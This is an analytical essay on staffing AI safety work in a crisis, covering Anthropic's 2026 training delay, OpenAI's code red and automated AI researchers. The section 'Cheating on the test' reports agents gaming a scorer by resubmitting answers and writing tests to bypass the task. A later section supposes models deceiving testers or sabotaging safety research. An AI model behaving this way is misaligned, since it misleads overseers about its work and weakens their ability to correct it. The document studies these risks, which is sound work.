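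Staff moved from capabilities to safety could start useful work 25 days sooner than outside reservists. They don't have to be released or vetted, and they need 15 days to learn their new jobs. The outsiders need 40 days to get started, including 30 to learn the work. Suppose a company moves 60 people, as many as turned out from the 100-person outside reserve. In a 90-day crisis, they would supply 60 × 75 = 4,500 useful person-days, compared with 60 × 50 = 3,000 from the outsiders. In a six-week crisis, they would supply 60 × 27 = 1,620, compared with 60 × 2 = 120.

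Double-counting also matters less, because taking an engineer off a company's next model mainly delays that model, and the delay may make the emergency easier to handle. But these engineers still couldn't judge their own company's models independently.

### Which skills carry over

In November 2026, Anthropic was moving staff from three teams that build and run its models to safety work. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, names the teams and lists some of the company's security and alignment projects. The table pairs each team with a project that seems to suit its skills. The pairings and the last column are guesses.

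| Old team | Its usual work | Safety project | What its members might have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Letting a model practise tasks and rewarding success | Cleaning up the practice tasks | How to spot a model that pleases the grader without doing what people want |
| Pretraining | Teaching a model from huge amounts of text | Cleaning up the training data | Which material makes a model behave badly |
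| Inference | Running finished models | Building highly restricted computer clusters for sensitive models | How a thief or the model itself might get around the restrictions |

Most of this work is engineering that the teams already know how to do. Judging the results of safety research is harder to learn. Capabilities engineers usually try to raise a score, and a higher score usually means a better model. In safety work, a model may score well because it recognised the test, so an engineer used to raising scores could train away the warning signs without fixing the problem.

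The job may also increasingly require judgement. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees' attention had become the limit on what the agents could achieve, and hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. These findings cover the whole company, but they suggest that a transferred engineer would spend much of the day checking agents' work. Even a good engineer who can tell whether an agent's code runs may not know whether its experiment proves anything about safety.

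### A code red and a broken promise

Companies can move people quickly when they want to. On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would delay work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that it could improve ChatGPT. Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible.

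OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. The code red only partly explains the quick release, since an OpenAI executive said that the extra resources had helped but that the model had been in development for months. The transfers were also fairly easy, because people moved from one kind of product work to another.

OpenAI's best-known commitment to safety research went much worse. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said it would give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Some of the team's members transferred from other parts of OpenAI.

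The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it within days. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can focus on one goal for a few weeks more easily than it can protect a budget for four years. But a safety team would also struggle to keep its resources through a long crunch period. Managers would have a reason to borrow its computers at every product launch, and they could take back its engineers in another code red.

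### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive announced a larger move on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, though he thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

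Anthropic delayed training because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

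*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had left the main capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards work in recent months. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. This is far more people than the outside reserves in most of the earlier examples could have supplied at once, and they already worked at Anthropic.

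It is less clear whether computing power also moved to safety research. The news reports give staff numbers but not the share of computing power used for safety. The restricted clusters are meant to protect sensitive models while they train or run, so they don't necessarily give safety researchers more computers. Postponing a large training run should free some machines, but capabilities researchers could use them, because Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research. Amodei expects that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

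One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers, which would be a lot to do just to disguise a normal break between models. Outsiders could settle the question more easily if Anthropic published how much computing power it used before and after November.

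### How much time the delay buys

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the model behind the estimate probably understates the effect slightly.

The estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so a training run that starts in January should use better methods than one that started in November. Amodei's expectation of a longer delay doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate, because he was writing about Anthropic's next model, while the forecasters were writing about the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

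The estimate covers only the postponed training run. Moving more than 100 engineers off capabilities work could slow progress further, especially if several of them led teams. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the January model will be, though safety was Anthropic's stated reason for waiting.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period after each new frontier model during which the company does not use the model for capabilities research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei suggests that a law should require 60 to 90 days.

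| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
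| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are very uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

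A few weeks could still matter if the crunch period is close. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. On that view, 100 extra safety engineers would help but could not substitute for those years of slowdown.

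### Competitors, shareholders and supervisors

A commercial code red is meant to help a company catch up with its rivals, whereas moving staff to safety may let those rivals get ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the consequences of falling behind lead every frontier company to spend too little on safety. A company would find it easier to move staff if it knew its rivals were doing the same.

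Shareholders may object too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion company that is losing some of the allies who helped make it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to put its mission ahead of profit, but its employees also gain when the share price rises. The recent delay is mildly encouraging because Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading publicly, when it had more to lose than before the listing.

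Even a willing company may not have enough safety leads to direct the newcomers. If each newcomer took half of an experienced colleague's day, as in the earlier example, 100 newcomers would occupy 50 safety researchers full-time. Anthropic may have eased this problem by moving dozens of people first, since some of them could now help the next group. The senior capabilities leads can manage people and organise projects, but they will need someone to tell them which safety projects are worth doing.

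### Should safety staff leave?

Some of the people who could give that advice have left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at the company, but Benton had left its safety team about two weeks earlier and was about to join the testing group METR.

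On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) called on others to follow. Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He argues that the companies' safety work doesn't slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be less responsible.

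Bengio wants people who leave AI companies to help build safer AI elsewhere, including at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them. He also has something to offer them, since Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all that company staff have far more information and resources than the public.

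Probably the best argument for staying at an AI company is that only its own staff can change how its models behave before release. For example, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes taking a job that involves helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

Amodei argues more broadly that a careful company can improve the whole industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He argues that the company also pushes others to go faster by competing for the lead. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

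A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that a careful company shouldn't stop alone if things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does. These numbers are illustrative, and they apply better to a company than to one employee. A researcher who resigns probably changes the odds of a good outcome by much less than 20 percentage points in either direction.

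Surge staffing requires experienced safety researchers both inside and outside AI companies. Those inside are needed to direct the engineers moved from capabilities work, and outside testers and governments need people who know how the companies work. Benton's move to METR may therefore be more useful in a crisis than a move to an unrelated job. But his knowledge of Anthropic's newest models will go out of date, so METR will still need access to them.

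### What a credible commitment would name

Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, don't seem to require such transfers. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out tests and safeguards, but none specified how many staff or what share of computing power had to move to safety work in an emergency. Amodei describes Anthropic's latest steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

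To make its promise believable, a company could settle five things in advance. The last column of the table gives an invented example.

| | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | Anthropic's 2026 move | A more credible promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None, since it started at once | The company's own judgement | A published test result |
| People | A new team with two named leaders | Dozens, then more than 100 | 100 engineers and 20 safety leads, listed by name inside the company |
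| Computing power | 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 | No published share | 20% of what it uses each month |
| Duration | Four years | At least six weeks for the training delay | At least 90 days |
| Outside check | None | Outside evaluators already work in the company | Evaluators inspect staff lists and computer logs every month |

The amount of computing power a company promises depends on whether the share is of what it has today or of what it uses each month. If its computing power doubles every year, 20% of what it has today will be only 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two. A share of monthly use would keep pace with the company's growth.

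The trigger should be something the company already measures. Anthropic has a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Constantin reports that the company said it had reached that threshold a few weeks before the delay. Under a preset rule, the staff could have moved automatically at that point. However, a company that measures its own progress may be tempted to find that it is just below the threshold, so the outside evaluators should check that result too.

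The people on the list could spend a week or two each year with the safety team, which would shorten their ramp-up time and show the leads who is good at the work. They should also know whether they can return to their old jobs afterwards. Lotz reports that Anthropic's evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could probably confirm whether engineers had actually moved to safety work.

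Managers could still cancel a voluntary promise when a competitor released a better model. Amodei's proposed law would make cancelling less attractive by letting the government block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. A company with a blocked model would then have a commercial reason to move its best engineers to safety work, and OpenAI's code red suggests the move could start within days.

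## Automated AI researchers as an alternative to human reserves

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little human help. If such systems can do most safety work, there may be little need for a reserve of people. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Two months earlier it had announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had spent 21 hours on a single research question.

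### The case against a human reserve

Most of the delays that weaken a human reserve don't apply to AI agents. A copy of a model has no employer who must release it, and its skills don't fade between emergencies. Once engineers have given one agent its instructions, tools and accounts, they can start hundreds more with the same setup. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the agents would be working on familiar kinds of systems.

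Some recent results came faster than a reserve could assemble. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008, concerns how many times a computer must look at its input. If the input has a hidden pattern, a quantum computer sometimes needs exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern.

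The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) set a research system using a non-public Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that some specialists had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture. In the earlier example of a 100-person reserve, employers took 10 days just to release their staff.

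The proof was one of many. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that later that month AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and determined how fast the computation needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size.

AI is also getting better at ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that pace, a reserve could spend its first year training people for tasks that agents had already taken over.

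### Ten working years in 21 hours

The DNA search used 950 agents for 21 hours, or 19,950 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about ten working years. The 100-person reserve supplied 3,000 person-days in a 90-day crisis, or 24,000 hours at eight hours a day. The 950 agents would have reached that total in just over 25 hours.

These figures measure time, not output. An agent can read far more in an hour than a person can, but it can also waste the hour repeating another agent's work. The total also assumes that all 950 agents ran throughout.

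The agents produced much less than one would expect from the number of hours they worked. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). That is about 1,000 agent-hours per report. To learn how many human hours this replaced, Anthropic would have to give biologists the same search.

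### How much did people guide the search?

The agents' main discovery was an enzyme system with a long array of DNA repeats, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic reports in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company says people wrote the initial prompt and later did the laboratory work.

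Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work described essentially the same thing. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them. He thinks it more likely that people gave the search much more direction and prior knowledge than the company suggests. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, The New York Times reported.

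Other scientists disagree about how much the agents did alone. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He pointed out that the paper's six authors include four senior molecular biologists. According to Recul, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agents did use their own judgement about what mattered in the data.

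Both views could be partly right. The agents may have chosen the candidates themselves after experts had pointed them at a promising family of enzymes. The number of experts needed to start a search would matter a great deal in an emergency. A company could start dozens of searches at once if any competent engineer can write the prompt, but it would soon run out of specialists if each search takes several senior ones who know where to look.

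In another Anthropic project, Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. The company gave the models a prompt of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. People only have to write such a prompt once, but nobody would have written one yet for a new kind of crisis.

### Agents that do alignment research

The most relevant experiment had agents work on AI safety itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a small version of a central problem: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the human supervisor and a stronger one for the capable system. The agents had to train the strong model to pick the better of two chat replies, and could train it only on the weak model's unreliable judgements.

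The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. The human researchers' best score, 0.23 of the gap recovered, would bring the student to 64.6%, and the agents' best score, 0.97, would bring it to 79.4%.

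| | Two researchers | Nine Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total |
| Approach | Tuned four existing methods | Proposed and tested their own ideas |
| Gap recovered | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods rather than looking for new ones. But agents cost less per hour. Anthropic puts their total cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing for experiments. At that rate, 24,000 agent-hours would cost $528,000. Paying reservists for the same number of hours, or 3,000 eight-hour days, would cost $1.9 million at the 2025 federal limit for experts of about $630 a day.

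People still chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring system, gave each agent a broad direction to explore, and checked the resulting ideas. The agents decided which experiments to run.

The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set up this trial badly. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so current agents would probably do better.

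### Cheating on the test

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions and see the score. An agent could change one answer and resubmit, and if the score went up, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure about.

On the coding problems, the automated researchers bypassed both models by writing and running tests to find out which programs worked. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the datasets resistant to cheating but predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

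In a crisis, a company under pressure might adopt a method because of an excellent score the agents obtained this way. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They conclude that the main limit on alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good tests.

### When checking saves time

Agents save people time only if checking their work is quick enough. Suppose a specialist could do a task in t hours. An agent succeeds with probability p, and the specialist spends c hours checking its work and redoes the task if the agent failed. The specialist then spends c + (1 − p) × t hours on average, so using the agent saves time when:

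c < p × t

For a 20-hour task and a success rate of 41%, the check must take less than 8.2 hours. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the limit would have been half an hour. The formula assumes that the specialist catches every failure, so in practice the agent needs a somewhat higher success rate.

Better tools can prevent some failures. Anthropic reports a case study in which scientists asked several AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough until the scientists added a program built for the task, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. A reserve could build and test such tools before a crisis.

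Mathematics is unusually easy to check because Lean, a proof checker, can verify a proof line by line, though a person must still make sure that the formal statement means what it should. There is no comparable tool for deciding whether an AI model is safe.

### Computing power and responsibility

Agents need computers that may be in use elsewhere. In the protein project, Anthropic let the models use up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time in a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That is about 260 chips running continuously, so ten similar sessions at once could need up to about 2,600.

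A company may want the same chips for its customers or its next model, which is another form of double-counting. After a theft, it might also have to disconnect some of its machines. A government or independent group without enough chips of its own would have to rent them, possibly from the company it was investigating.

Officials also need a person who can explain a result and take responsibility for it. PSI used AI models to write the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. But David Turturean, who developed the research system, reviewed the paper and is responsible for its correctness, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026).

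People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct result. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the proof ruled out only one kind of quantum advantage, which most experts already doubted, and did not affect the quantum method for breaking widely used encryption. An official who had read only Domingos's post might have cancelled an urgent encryption upgrade.

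Four Stanford and MIT researchers who knew the subject well wrote a clearer explanation of the proof. But Aaronson wonders whether people will ever have time to digest all the new results. A safety team could face a similar backlog of results with much less time to work through it.

### If the models can't be trusted

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model has been deceiving its testers. It could assign 1,000 copies of the model to find out why, but it would be relying on the system under suspicion. All of the copies could have the same hidden aim, whereas a group of 1,000 human reservists might include a few spies.

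In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), written before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith worried that an AI system with its own aims might sabotage safety research or deliberately do it badly. Even a system without such aims might learn to produce work that impresses its reviewers but is wrong. Carlsmith thought this was a greater danger in conceptual research, such as arguments about how future systems will behave, than in experiments, where feedback is clearer.

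He still thought that safe automation had a real chance. One reply to the worry is that research is often easier to check than to produce. Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' ideas in far less time than coming up with them would have taken. However, they expect ideas that are harder to check if developers train agents only to get good results, and suggest also training agents to explain their work clearly.

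A company could also have an older model, or one from a competitor, do the research or check it. This need not slow the work much, since a company's previous model is often only slightly worse. But two models may have the same fault if their developers trained them in similar ways, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked independently.

These replies are fairly convincing for work with a clear result, such as finding the route a thief used or repairing a faulty test, but weaker for deciding whether a suspect model is safe to use again. For that decision, a company should want evidence that people can follow without trusting the model, even if agents from elsewhere helped to collect it.

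### How teams of agents waste effort

Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each received a different research direction with nine that received none. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly, and finished with a lower score.

The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods and measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

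H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six choose one family and three choose another, H is 0.9. If all nine choose the same family, H is 0, and additional agents would mostly repeat the same work.

In smaller trials during development, agents also did worse when they had too much direction, such as having to follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. They did best when each was given a vague starting point and planned the rest itself. They also did better when each had its own copy of all the agents' findings to browse than when they had to search a shared database.

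*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) found that teams of agents helped with tasks that divide into parallel parts but did worse than a single agent when each step depended on the one before. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) traced failures to poor system design, agents that misunderstood or ignored one another, and weak checking of the final result. Both studies used older models, so current agents may coordinate better.

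This is much like Brooks's problem with programmers. A team of 950 agents has 450,775 possible pairs, far too many for all of them to talk to one another. The DNA search could largely avoid this problem because agents can examine different enzymes separately. Finding out why one model deceives its testers might be harder to divide.

### What should reservists train to do?

The evidence supports giving agents most of the searching and experimenting, while people choose the problems and decide what to believe.

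| Work in a crisis | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs, code or data | Do nearly all of it | Check the findings and a sample of what the agents rejected |
| Run experiments with a measurable result | Propose and run them | Assign different directions and keep some test data secret |
| Design the tests | Suggest tests and look for loopholes | Decide what a good score would prove |
| Judge whether a suspect model is safe | Collect evidence, using other models | Make the judgement |
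| Release a model or shut it down | Prepare the options | Decide and answer for the result |

Reservists should therefore train to direct and check AI researchers. In an exercise, organisers could give them 20 reports written by AI agents, some with hidden faults such as leaked test answers. The organisers would record how many faults each person found, how many good reports they rejected and how long they took.

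If each of the 20 reports from the DNA search took a specialist two days to check, ten reservists could finish in four days. Checking all 3,500 candidates the same way would take 7,000 person-days, more than twice what the 100-person reserve could supply, so people would have to leave most of the filtering to the agents.

They could still test the filter by checking a random sample of the rejected candidates. If 1% of the agents' rejections were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one mistake. At half an hour per candidate, checking the sample would take 150 hours, or two working days for ten people.

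A reserve that supervises AI agents could be smaller than one that does the research itself, but its members would need more experience. Someone who has never run an experiment will struggle to notice what is wrong with an agent's experiment, so reservists should keep doing some research themselves. The reserve should also hold at least one exercise a year without the newest models, since a company might have to switch them off on the first day of a crisis.

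Agents may soon be better than people at much of the checking too. Organisers could test this each time an important new model appears by giving agents the same 20 reports and comparing their results with people's. If the agents consistently found more of the faults, the reserve could stop recruiting people for routine checks and keep those whom officials would trust to judge a suspect model.
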